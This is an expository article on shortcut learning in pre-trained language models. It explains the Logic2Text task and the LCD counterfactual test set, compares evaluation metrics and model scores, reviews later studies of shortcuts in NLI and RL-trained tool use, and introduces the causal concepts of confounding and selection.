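# Shortcut learning in pre-trained language models: causal analysis, and remedies from hierarchical structure and counterfactual data

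## Background: shortcuts, language models and logical forms

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model gets its training examples right by relying on a feature that merely correlates with the right answer in those examples. The model fails on data where that correlation does not hold. Researchers have found shortcut learning in image classifiers, medical software and language models, the networks that predict and write text.

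In *Investigating the Robustness of Natural Language Generation from Logical Forms*, Liu, Gan and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to write one sentence about a table. The model received the table's caption and a formal expression fixing what the sentence must state. One table lists ice hockey games from the New Jersey Devils' 2007–08 season by date, score and attendance. Given an expression that picks out the best-attended game and looks up its date, GPT-2 correctly wrote that this game took place on November 17th. Liu and colleagues then changed the expression to pick out the latest game and look up its attendance, which was 15,081. GPT-2 wrote "the game with the highest attendance was the game played in 2005". The sentence is fluent, but it describes the wrong game and gives a year outside the season.

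They suspect the cause is the training data, in which many expressions apply the "row with the largest value" function to the attendance column and are paired with sentences containing "the highest attendance". A model can do well on such data by producing that phrase whenever an expression contains both the function and the column name, regardless of their positions.

A *spurious correlation* is a statistical association between two variables that does not come from one causing the other. Here, the correlation is between the function and the word "attendance". A *shortcut* is a feature a model uses because it predicts the output in the training data, though the link may not hold elsewhere. The distinction is useful because a dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a given model never uses, although Liu and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*,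 Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) offer a more practical test, which counts a correlation as spurious when we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

GPT-2 is now outdated for this job, but the underlying problem persists in newer models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) assembled 124 spurious patterns in questions about images and found that 15 large vision-language models, including some that were then state of the art, frequently relied on such patterns. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) is still investigating how models learn them.

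### The Logic2Text task

The hockey example comes from the dataset introduced in *Logic2Text* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which contains 10,753 descriptions of 5,554 Wikipedia tables. Each description is paired with a *logical form*, a formal expression that states exactly what the description must say about the table. Given the logical form and some context from the table, a model has to write the description.

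The logical form is useful because a table alone supports an enormous number of true sentences. Earlier models had to choose one and work out the facts, and the best of them produced factually correct sentences only 20.2% of the time. GPT-2 with the logical form reached 82.4%. In a stricter check, two computer science graduate students judged whether each sentence matched the meaning of its logical form. GPT-2 passed on 73.0% of 200 samples, compared with 92.0% for the human-written references.

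Chen and colleagues collected the sentences before the logical forms. Crowd workers described whatever they found interesting in a table, using one of seven types of logic for each description, such as counting, comparing two rows or naming an extreme (a "superlative"). Other workers then answered questions about each description, such as which column it concerned, whether it picked the maximum or the minimum, and which row it was about. Their answers determined the logical form. Software ran every form against its table and discarded those that were not true, and another round of workers checked that each remaining form matched its description in meaning. Collecting the sentences first makes them natural, but it also means that the mix of logical forms reflects what people like to say about tables, which matters a good deal for the causal account later on.

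The seven types also tend to use particular vocabulary. *Improving Logical-Level Natural Language Generation with Topic-Conditioned Data Augmentation* (2021) points out that superlative descriptions usually contain words like "most" or "highest", while the logical forms for counting tend to contain the functions `eq` and `count`. Some of these regularities are legitimate, because "highest" is often the right word for a maximum. They become a problem when a model also chooses the noun by learned association.

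Chen and colleagues gave their models the caption, the column names, the table's contents and the logical form. Liu and colleagues supplied a short prompt ("Describe the logical form:"), the caption and the logical form, but left out the table's rows. Their models don't need the rows, because the logical form already contains the answer, such as the date of the best-attended game. Their experiments therefore measure whether a model reads the logical form correctly, which is narrower than the symbolic reasoning over tables they speak of. Leaving out the contents probably has little effect on performance. When Chen and colleagues removed them from GPT-2's input, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with the wording of a reference sentence, fell only from 31.44 to 30.42.

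### Reading a logical form

The expression for the correct hockey sentence is:

`eq { hop { argmax { all_rows ; attendance } ; date } ; november 17 } = true`

Its functions (`eq`, `hop`, `argmax`) are its *operators*, and the column names they act on (`attendance`, `date`) are *headers*. Evaluation runs from the inside out:

1. `argmax { all_rows ; attendance }` takes all the rows of the table and returns the one with the largest value under "attendance". That is the game with 19,621 spectators.
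2. `hop { … ; date }` takes that row and returns its value under "date", which is November 17.
3. `eq { … ; november 17 }` compares this value with "november 17" and returns true, since the two are equal.

As a tree, the expression has `eq` at the root. The children of `eq` are `hop` and the value "november 17", the children of `hop` are `argmax` and "date", and the children of `argmax` are `all_rows` and "attendance".

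```
eq
├── hop
│   ├── argmax
│   │   ├── all_rows
│   │   └── attendance
│   └── date
└── november 17
```

This tree has seven nodes, three of them operators, so it is slightly simpler than the average Logic2Text form with its nine nodes.

In the tree, `argmax` sits directly above "attendance" and has no direct link to "date". A language model, however, normally receives the *linearised* logical form: a flat string of tokens (words or pieces of words), with the tree shown only by brackets. Compare the string above with the one for the latest game:

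`eq { hop { argmax { all_rows ; date } ; attendance } ; 15081 } = true`

Both strings contain the same two headers and the same operators in the same order. Apart from the final value, they differ only in that "date" and "attendance" have swapped places across a closing bracket. The flat string loses no information, since the tree can be rebuilt by matching the brackets, but it no longer connects each operator directly to its arguments, and the model has to learn to recover that connection from punctuation. A model that relies only on which words are present has almost no basis for distinguishing the two expressions. Yet they require very different sentences, even in the choice of adjective, because `argmax` over attendance is "highest", while `argmax` over dates is "latest".

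### Pre-training, fine-tuning and attention

In *pre-training*, a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, and in doing so it picks up grammar and many facts. *Fine-tuning* then continues the training on examples of one task. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how this approach replaced the older practice of training a specialised system from scratch on a large labelled dataset, and *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) still gives the two stages as the typical recipe. Fine-tuning can be very short. Chen and colleagues' version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, needed around 500 updates on batches of 32 examples, which is less than two passes through their training set. A strong regularity in a few thousand examples can evidently shape a model's behaviour quickly.

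During fine-tuning on Logic2Text, the model adjusts its parameters to maximise

$$J = \sum_{(X,Y)} \sum_{i} \log P(Y_i \mid Y_{<i}, X),$$

where X is the input, Y is the reference sentence and Y_i is its i-th token. In words, the model should give each next token of the human sentence as high a probability as possible, given the input and the tokens before it. Nothing in the formula refers to operators, headers or trees.

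The network is a transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its main component is self-attention, which lets each token draw information from other tokens. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It compares a token's query with the keys of all tokens, including its own, by dot product, then scales the scores and converts them into weights that add up to one. The token's new representation is the weighted average of the values. An *attention mask* is a table that says which tokens each token may draw information from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the operation as softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k + M)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d_k is the length of a key and M is the mask. An entry of 0 in M leaves a connection open, and an entry of minus infinity reduces its weight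 to exactly zero. GPT-2's mask blocks all later tokens, so the representation of `argmax` cannot include the header that follows it, and the network can combine the two only at the header or later. The mask leaves all other connections open, so `argmax` and a header that belongs to `hop` can exchange information as freely as `argmax` and its own argument.

### Why training rewards shortcuts

Most machine learning follows the principle of *empirical risk minimisation*: choose the model with the smallest average error over the training examples,

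$$R(f) = \frac{\ell_1(f) + \ell_2(f) + \dots + \ell_n(f)}{n},$$

where n is the number of examples and ℓ_i(f) is the error of model f on the i-th of them. The Logic2Text objective has this form, with the negative log-probability of the reference sentence as the error. Any feature that lowers the average is useful under this criterion, whatever the reason for its connection with the output. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) and, more recently, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, both make this point about average-error training.

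An example with invented numbers shows how strongly training can favour a shortcut. Suppose ten different headers can follow the words "the highest", and the header is "attendance" in 90 of every 100 training sentences. A model that guesses evenly among the ten has an average error of ln 10, or about 2.30. A model that ignores the logical form, always gives "attendance" a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine headers has an average error of about 0.54. A model that read the brackets in the logical form perfectly would have an error of zero. The shortcut therefore achieves about three quarters of the possible reduction in error, and only ten of every 100 sentences still produce a large error that would train the model to do better.

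Arjovsky and colleagues give a cleaner example with three numerical variables. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. Y equals X₁ plus noise with variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise with variance 1. The best least-squares prediction of Y from both puts a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) on the cause and σ²/(σ² + 1) on the consequence. With σ² = 10, those weights are 1/11 and 10/11, so nearly all the weight goes to the consequence because it is the less noisy predictor. These weights are correct for data of this kind, but if someone sets X₂ to a million by hand, the prediction for Y jumps to about 900,000 although Y has not changed.

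*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) shows, in theory and in experiments, that a model trained to minimise average error can rely on a spurious feature even when the reliable one is both simple and fully predictive. This case falls outside the usual explanations, which are that neither feature fully predicts the output, so the best predictor combines them, or that the spurious feature is simpler to learn. Logic2Text is a less extreme case. Its reliable feature is the brackets, which nearly always determine which header belongs to which operator, but matching brackets is surely harder to learn than noticing that two words are both present.

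### Two kinds of test set

The standard way to evaluate a model is to test it on a random part of the data set aside before training. This test set is *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) with the training set, meaning both come from the same source by the same process. An *out-of-distribution* test set differs from the training data in some systematic way.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show the difference with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the positions changed, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify by location rather than shape. Counting white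 pixels would also have passed the first test, since the moons were smaller. No i.i.d. test could have distinguished either rule from the intended one, which was to classify by shape.

Random splitting is part of the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, whose makers shuffled the writers so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures. Shuffling allows a fair comparison between models but discards information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next. Logic2Text has a milder form of this weakness. Its 8,566 training, 1,095 development and 1,092 test examples share no tables, so models are tested on new ones. But the same kind of worker wrote all the descriptions under the same instructions, and a preference for writing about big crowds carries over from one set to the other, so Liu and colleagues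 had to write test examples by hand to see the shortcut fail.

A shortcut can even raise a model's score on i.i.d. test data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves this for a class of regression models, and Grunenwald and colleagues measured it on text. They compared ordinary training with a method that penalises features whose predictive value varies between parts of the training data, using three datasets and three ways of creating a shortcut. Ordinary training scored 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points higher in all nine combinations while the shortcut held, but 6.9 to 58.1 points lower in all nine when they reversed it. A leaderboard built on i.i.d. data would therefore have ranked the more robust method second every time. A complete reversal is harsher than most changes in deployment, so the gaps measured after reversal overstate the usual loss.

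### A little causal vocabulary

To call a correlation spurious is to make a claim about causes, and researchers use terms from causal inference to make such claims precise. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) explains these terms with the example of an online forum where each post carries a male or female icon. Suppose every new user starts with the male icon, only experienced users change it, and experienced users write posts that get more likes. Posts with a female icon will then get more likes on average, even if readers ignore the icons.

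A *causal graph* is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. For the forum, it has one arrow from experience to icon and another from experience to likes. The question is whether to draw a third, from icon to likes. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out an effect that an arrow would only allow for. Experience is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither causes the other. In Logic2Text, Liu and colleagues treat the preferences of the people who described the tables as a confounder.

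An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. The forum could flip a coin to choose the icon for each post and forbid users to change it. Experience would then have no influence on the icon, and any difference in likes that persisted over many posts would have to come from the icon. A *counterfactual* concerns a single case, such as how many likes this post would have received with the other icon. Nobody can observe that directly, because each post has only one icon.

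Language models are easier to study in this respect because a researcher can run the same model on two versions of an input and compare the results. The hard part is writing a good second version, called a *counterfactual example*. To make one, a researcher copies an example, changes only one chosen feature, and corrects the output to match. In the hockey case, Liu and colleagues changed which header `argmax` applies to and left the table alone. They also had to replace "november 17" with 15081 to keep the logical form true, and write a new reference sentence about the latest game.

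## How counterfactual tests show reliance on shortcuts

A counterfactual test compares a model's scores on ordinary examples with its scores on edited versions that change the feature suspected of being a shortcut. A model that follows the intended rule should do about as well on both, while one that relies on the shortcut should do worse on the edited versions and make the specific mistakes that following the shortcut would produce.

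Some edits don't change the right answer. For example, if someone renames a variable without changing what the code does, the code's output stays the same, so a model that gives a different answer about the output was using the name. Other edits change the right answer but barely change the text, as in the hockey example. These take more work because someone has to find the new answer for every example.

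### The making of LCD

Liu and colleagues call their test set LCD, for Logical Counterfactual Data. It has 809 examples, which they made by hand from the development and test sets of Logic2Text. The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Pick an example in which an operator acts on a header that it often goes with, such as `argmax` over "attendance".
2. Replace that header with one that rarely goes with the operator, such as "date".
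3. Leave the table unchanged and adjust the rest of the logical form to fit it.
4. Write the sentence that the new logical form calls for.

The edited hockey form still contains the word "attendance", now as an argument of `hop`, and Liu and colleagues chose "date" as the replacement for this reason. If they had instead asked for the score of the latest game, the form would have contained `argmax` but not "attendance". A model that had merely learned to write "the highest attendance" when both words appear would then not have used that shortcut, and might have passed by luck. Because "attendance" remains in the form, following the shortcut produces a different sentence from following the brackets.

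Another LCD example, about the 2003–04 Scottish League Cup, shows GPT-2 taking the bait:

`eq { hop { argmax { all_rows ; score } ; attendance } ; 5032 } = true`

The reference sentence is "the game with the highest score had 5032 spectators". GPT-2 wrote that the highest attendance was 5032.

Not every example follows this procedure. In one about the Eurovision Song Contest, Liu and colleagues kept the header "televote" and changed `argmax` to `argmin`, so that the sentence had to name the song with the smallest share of the vote. In another, they replaced nearly the whole logical form. The original meant that most games at one stadium drew more than 24,999 people, and the new one selects the most recent game with fewer than 30,000. This is hardly a counterfactual example in the strict sense, since much more than one feature has changed. Liu and colleagues don't report how many examples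 of each type there are, so a score on LCD measures how well a model handles unusual combinations of operators and headers, including but not limited to swapped headers with bait.

### BLEC and BLEC*

A model can word a correct sentence in many ways, so Liu and colleagues needed a score that doesn't depend on matching the reference. They took one from Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic-Consistency Text Generation from Semantic Parses*, who called it BLEC (Bidirectional Logic Evaluation of Consistency). Liu and colleagues define it as

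$$\text{BLEC} = \frac{\sum_{s \in D} I_s(\text{operators}, \text{numbers})}{|D|},$$

where D is the test set, |D| is its size, and I_s is 1 if the generated sentence for example s contains the operators and numbers of its logical form and 0 if it does not. A word such as "highest" can stand for `argmax`.

GPT-2's sentence about the Scottish League Cup has "highest" and it has 5032, so it should pass, although it describes the wrong quantity. BLEC ignores headers, and headers are what LCD is mostly about. Liu and colleagues therefore added them to the check:

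$$\text{BLEC}^{*} = \frac{\sum_{s \in D} I_s(\text{operators}, \text{numbers}, \text{headers})}{|D|}.$$

The Scottish sentence now fails, because the header "score" is missing from it.

BLEC* still checks only whether certain words are present, not which header goes with which operator, and a model relying on a shortcut is likely to get that pairing wrong. For example, the invented sentence "the date with the highest attendance was 15081" is nonsense, but it contains every word that BLEC* would look for with the edited hockey form.

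The check can also reject good sentences. Liu and colleagues describe one in which a model left out the header "nation" because it had already written "west germany". Taken literally, the rule would even reject the human reference for the edited hockey example, "the latest game drew 15081 attendance", because it doesn't contain the word "date".

The formulas also seem to omit one of the original's two checks. Shu and colleagues matched in both directions, so a key word in the sentence with no counterpart in the logical form counted as an error. Liu and colleagues describe only the check from logical form to sentence, which would miss a claim invented in the sentence. Even the two-way version had a correlation of 0.66 with human judgements, which was better than BLEU and the other general-purpose scores that Shu and colleagues tried but accounts for less than half of the variation in those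 judgements.

Because of these weaknesses, the most trustworthy numbers come from human evaluation. Liu and colleagues drew random samples of 100 generated sentences and checked by hand whether each agreed with its logical form.

### How four models scored

Liu and colleagues trained four kinds of model on the ordinary Logic2Text training set. The pointer-generator network is a 2017 design that can copy words from its input. SNOWBALL is a training method by Shu and colleagues, who repeatedly altered logical forms by rule, used a model to generate sentences for them, and trained on the results that a second model rated as reliable. GPT-2 processes its input from left to right. T5, which was built to turn one text into another, processes the whole input before generating any output. Liu and colleagues started T5 from CodeT5, a version pre-trained on program code, because its nested function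 calls resemble logical forms.

| Model | BLEC*, standard test | BLEC*, LCD | BLEC, standard test | BLEC, LCD | Human check, standard test | Human check, LCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 40.11 | 11.62 | 70.42 | 33.13 | 51 | 13 |
| SNOWBALL | 72.89 | 51.92 | 85.35 | 82.94 | 77 | 52 |
| GPT-2 | 61.17 | 28.18 | 83.52 | 58.96 | 71 | 31 |
| T5 | 71.61 | 41.78 | 88.00 | 70.58 | 83 | 41 |

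GPT-2 loses 54% of its BLEC* score on LCD, and T5 loses 42%. In the human check, each model's score falls by about 40 points. A percentage based on 100 sentences can easily be off by about nine points, but that is too little to explain a 40-point fall. The human check gave GPT-2 71% on the standard test, close to the 73.0% that two graduate students gave it in the original Logic2Text work, so the human checks don't look unusually strict.

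SNOWBALL's results show how misleading BLEC can be. Its BLEC score falls only from 85.35 to 82.94, which would suggest that the model doesn't rely on shortcuts. But human evaluators found that its correct sentences fell from 77 to 52, and Liu and colleagues saw in its outputs that it was choosing the wrong headers.

SNOWBALL and T5 have almost equal BLEC* scores on the standard test, but SNOWBALL is ten points ahead on LCD. Its training on altered logical forms probably helped.

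Liu and colleagues suggest that T5 does better than GPT-2 because GPT-2 can use only part of the logical form at each token. This is plausible given GPT-2's attention mask, but T5 was also pre-trained on code, and the comparison can't separate the two advantages.

### What else could explain the fall

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models learned a spurious correlation between operators and headers. Performance certainly fell, but the test set could be harder for other reasons.

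The most serious rival explanation is that LCD contains combinations that are rare in training, so even a model with no shortcut might do badly on them. But a model that is merely unfamiliar with `argmax` over dates should make many kinds of errors, whereas one that relies on the shortcut should keep writing "the highest attendance". The published examples fit the shortcut explanation. Liu and colleagues also found that, after writing "highest" in the Scottish example, GPT-2 gave more attention to "attendance" than to "score". However, this is only one example, and they did not count how often each kind of mistake occurred.

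A simple control with two versions of each edited form would have settled much of this. Both versions would have the same rare pairing of operator and header, but only one would also contain the familiar header elsewhere as a distractor. If rarity were the whole problem, a model would do equally badly on both.

Crowd workers wrote the original sentences and Liu and colleagues wrote the new ones, but this difference should matter less because BLEC and BLEC* don't use the reference sentence, and the human check compares the output with the logical form. The choice of logical forms could still matter. People describing a table say what comes naturally, while someone looking for rare combinations may produce "the game with the highest score", which is odd when a column records results like 2–3. A human score on LCD would show how much of the fall in scores comes from such oddities, but Liu and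 colleagues don't report one.

LCD also draws on both the development and test sets, while the comparison scores come from the test set alone. This difference can hardly explain a fall in scores, because neither set shares tables with the training data, and if the development examples influenced any choices during training, they should have made LCD slightly easier. Still, it would have been better to score the models on the original versions of the examples that Liu and colleagues edited, and to compare each original with its edited copy. This would have controlled for the possibility that those originals may have been easier or harder than the average test example.

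So the test gives good evidence that these models don't reliably read the brackets, but weaker evidence about how much of the failure comes from the particular association between `argmax` and "attendance".

### From correlations in data to shortcuts in models

Researchers had found the same problem earlier in a simpler task, natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Entailed hypotheses often share many words with their premises, so a model can learn to answer "entailed" whenever the words overlap. In 2019 McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published HANS, a test set designed to detect this shortcut. For instance, "the judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't entail "the lawyer thanked the judge", although the words are the same. HANS has only two possible answers, entailed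 or not entailed, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, a standard inference dataset. BERT scored well over 80% on MNLI's test data but only about 52% on HANS. RoBERTa, which had stronger pre-training, scored about 74% on HANS. Better pre-training evidently reduced reliance on this shortcut a good deal, even though it wasn't designed to.

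HANS and LCD both depend on someone suspecting the right shortcut beforehand. Ravuru and Srivastava set out to automate the suspicion as well as the test:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reads batches of training examples without their answers and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false, such as "the hypothesis contains a word like 'no', 'not' or 'never'".
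2. Software runs the programs on 5,000 examples and looks for patterns that go with one particular answer. A pattern has to pass in one part of the sample and again in another.
3. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove a pattern while keeping the right answer. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the answer still holds.
4. The model under test reads both versions. Ravuru and Srivastava count the pattern as a shortcut if removing it lowers the probability of the associated answer by more than three percentage points on average, and if the drop is statistically significant.

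On MNLI, 625 proposals were reduced to ten patterns. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six, and this held in all three training runs of each model. Removing an overlap of more than two words between premise and hypothesis lowered the probability of "entailed" by 15 percentage points on average. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 percentage points.

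The three patterns that only BERT used show that a spurious correlation in the training data does not always become a shortcut. RoBERTa trained on the same dataset, yet its answers hardly changed when those patterns were removed. The difference was even clearer in reviews labelled by sentiment. Words like "stupid" and "superb" were strongly associated with the label, but when GPT-4o rewrote the reviews without them and kept the sentiment, BERT's probabilities shifted by less than one point on average. None of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test counted as a shortcut. This result comes from a single training run.

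Ravuru and Srivastava draw the same lesson from the tenth MNLI pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. This pattern had the strongest association with its answer, yet neither model met the threshold for using it. But that finding is uncertain. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than for some of the patterns that met the threshold. It missed the threshold because this drop was not statistically significant, and the test had only 27 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a sample of that size would detect an effect as large as the one observed only about a third of the time.

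The quality of the edits also limits what such a test can show. One reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the right answer. When several patterns occurred in the same example, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what any single pattern contributes. The method can also find only shortcuts that someone could write as a short program, which excludes shortcuts based on topic or style.

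Stronger pre-training did not help on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Both BERT and RoBERTa relied on all ten patterns that the search found. When GPT-4o removed the names of ethnic, religious or racial groups, the predicted probability of "toxic" fell by about 50 percentage points in both models, even though the edits were meant to leave the comments equally toxic. Ravuru and Srivastava also found that RoBERTa's accuracy on its worst group of comments was 3.3 points lower than BERT's accuracy on its own worst group.

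The same programs can sort training examples into balanced groups for retraining. The best method raised BERT's score on HANS by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, and lowered its MNLI score by at most 1.2 points. On CivilComments, retraining only BERT's last layer with the nine patterns that passed the strictest test raised accuracy on the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%. Using all ten patterns gave 70.7%, and the difference is smaller than the spread between training runs. Knowing exactly which correlations a model uses may therefore matter less for repairing the model than for understanding it.

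### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Training has changed a lot since BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Developers now often add *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out answers and receives a reward for good ones. The counterfactual tests below cover open models with 3 billion to 397 billion parameters but no leading closed model of 2026, so they don't show how such a model would do on a test like LCD.

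In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut themselves, which gave them much more control than Liu and colleagues had. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, access to web search and a Python interpreter. Its training set had 500 factual questions, where search helps, and 500 maths problems, where Python helps. They added a cue to every factual question, such as the line `Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]` or an instruction about how to mark the final answer. The cues had no bearing on whether search was necessary, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right.

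The trained model was then tested on maths problems with and without the cue. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, adding the `WEB_INDEX` line raised the rate of search calls from 0.9% to 40.1%. On harder problems from DeepMath, the rate rose from 2.7% to 22.6%. The untrained model and a model trained without cues showed differences of less than two points. The increase therefore depends on the model seeing the cue alongside search during training. Neither confusion caused by the cue itself nor reinforcement learning alone explains it.

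Testing only final answers would mostly have missed this. With the `WEB_INDEX` cue, the model made a pointless search, ignored the results, and usually still solved the problem. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the cue and 84.4% without it. With the cue about marking the answer, however, accuracy was lower by 8.6 points on DeepMath and 11.8 on GSM8K.

The cue clearly increased search calls only when the planted correlation was strong. When all the training examples with the answer-marking cue were search questions, the cue raised search calls on DeepMath by 21.7 points. At 80%, it raised them by 11.7 points. At 70% the effect was zero, and at 60% and 50% it was within about two points of zero. Yang and colleagues describe this as a threshold, but they ran each condition only once and with one cue, so the threshold could easily be different in other settings.

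When Yang and colleagues attached cues that suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the maths problems, the model showed no notable increase in Python calls on factual questions. During training, its accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths had stayed flat. They infer that a shortcut forms only for a tool that the model has learned to use well. When they swapped the cues between the tasks, programming cues attached to factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, so whether the cue's meaning fits the tool also seems to matter.

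If the inference about competence is right, getting better at a task can make a model more likely to use shortcuts on it. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one model and two tools, and the two tasks differ in many ways besides how well the model learned them. A more direct test would train a model on the same task to different levels of competence and measure the effect of the same cue at each level.

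To remedy this, Yang and colleagues had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each needless one. The cue then changed the search rate by at most 0.3 points.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested a different shortcut, falling back on familiar rules. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then rewrote test problems so that each contained a false rule the model had to follow. One problem said that addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, and asked for the value of (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. Under that rule, the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the answer is 3. The model multiplied first, as usual, and answered 1.

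The larger model scored 74.8% on a balanced set of ordinary problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones. The smaller model's score fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Three doctoral students examined 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 5% unsolvable and about 7% ambiguous, far too few to account for the fall. The published wrong answers are the ones the familiar rule would produce, as expected if the model relies on a shortcut. When a problem defined speed as time divided by distance, for example, the model still divided distance by time.

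The models were not scored on the rewritten problems before reinforcement learning, so that training can't be blamed for the habit, which may well have been there already. The familiar rules also differ from the other shortcuts here because they are correct in ordinary mathematics. A model ought to know the convention that multiplication comes before addition, whereas the association between "attendance" and "highest" is an accident of what people wrote about. The test therefore measures whether a model can set aside sound knowledge when instructed to, which may be harder than reading a bracket.

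The same work gives another reason to distrust ordinary test sets. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on the training part of MATH and another directly on the test questions. The two scored 74.04% and 74.00% on those test questions. Having seen the test gave no advantage, so a good score on unseen questions of this sort is weak evidence that a model would cope with a different sort. They tried to show this directly by training on 2,000 similar problems and testing on sets that were less and less like them. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the most similar set and lost 2.5 on the least similar, but each set had only 80 problems, so the loss amounts to two problems.

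### Shortcuts that nobody planted

All these tests began with a shortcut that researchers had planted or a pattern that they or their software had picked out in advance. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) started from odd behaviour instead. They ran open models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and took 30 responses to each. Another language model read the responses and flagged anything unexpected. It then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collected new responses, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

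In one case, a piece of code defined `randomNum(max, min)` to pick a random whole number from 0 to `max - 1` and add `min`. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, stated in 26 of 30 responses that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. When the investigating model renamed the parameters `a` and `b` without changing the arithmetic, the mistake occurred in 1 of 30 responses. The names `upper` and `lower` also caused it, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it. Gemma was evidently answering from what names like "max" and "min" usually mean, much as GPT-2 wrote what usually goes with `argmax` and "attendance" in the hockey example.

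Karvonen and colleagues found other cases in models as large as Qwen3.5-397B. Their method searches for surprising responses, so the cases it finds can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is.

They also tested whether looking inside the model helps predict the effect of editing its prompt. An AI agent read a transcript and judged whether a given edit would alter the behaviour. Its predictions were no better when it had any of three tools for interpreting the model's internal activity. The tools often detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other. This is a reason for caution about the attention scores in the Scottish League Cup example, because they show which parts of the text GPT-2 attended to, but not what would have changed its sentence.

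## Where spurious correlations come from: causal graphs of text data

A counterfactual test can show that a model relies on a shortcut, but not how the correlation got into the training data. The remedy depends on that origin, because collecting more data of the same kind weakens some shortcuts but not others.

Feder and colleagues say a spurious correlation requires a factor that carries information about both the text and the label in the training data, and whose connection with the label may not hold elsewhere. Their example is a program that predicts a diagnosis from doctors' notes. The notes come from several hospitals, which differ in how often they see the disease and in how their doctors write. Formatting habits therefore predict the diagnosis across the dataset, although they are useless within any single hospital. The program's accuracy falls at hospitals outside the training data.

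A correlation can also change between datasets without being spurious. Feder and colleagues point out that "boring" might count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance, but in both cases the word has a direct causal connection with the reviewer's opinion.

### Confounding and selection

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways a label and a feature can become associated although neither causes the other. In the paper, X is the text, Y is the label and Z is a feature that shouldn't influence the prediction.

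In *confounding*, Y and Z share a common cause. Suppose book buyers write more positive reviews than clothes buyers and are also more likely to mark other people's reviews as helpful. A dataset that covers both products will then show a link between positive tone and helpfulness votes, even if tone doesn't affect how readers vote.

In *selection*, the rule for including an example depends on both Y and Z. For instance, a dataset might contain only films with at least 100 reviews. In an invented example, there are 200 horror films and 200 romantic comedies, and half of each genre is good. All the comedies reach 100 reviews, but only the good horror films do. Every horror film in the dataset is then good, compared with half of the comedies, so genre predicts quality in the dataset even though it doesn't across all 400 films.

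The habits of people who write training examples can work like selection too. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, imagine a writer who thinks up examples at random. Whenever one combines a certain word, such as "amazing", with a negative label, the writer discards it with probability r and thinks up another. If the word was equally common with both labels to begin with, 1 − r negative examples survive for every positive one, so the share of positive examples among those with the word is

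$$\frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

With r = 0.5, that share is two thirds. Collecting more examples from the same writer doesn't help, because the share converges to two thirds. Gardner and colleagues claim only that this process produces data similar to what people write, not that people really work this way.

### Text before label, or label before text

Two datasets can contain the same kind of text and still have opposite causal structures:

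```
Text causes label:   tone → review → helpfulness votes
Label causes text:   star rating → review ← genre
```

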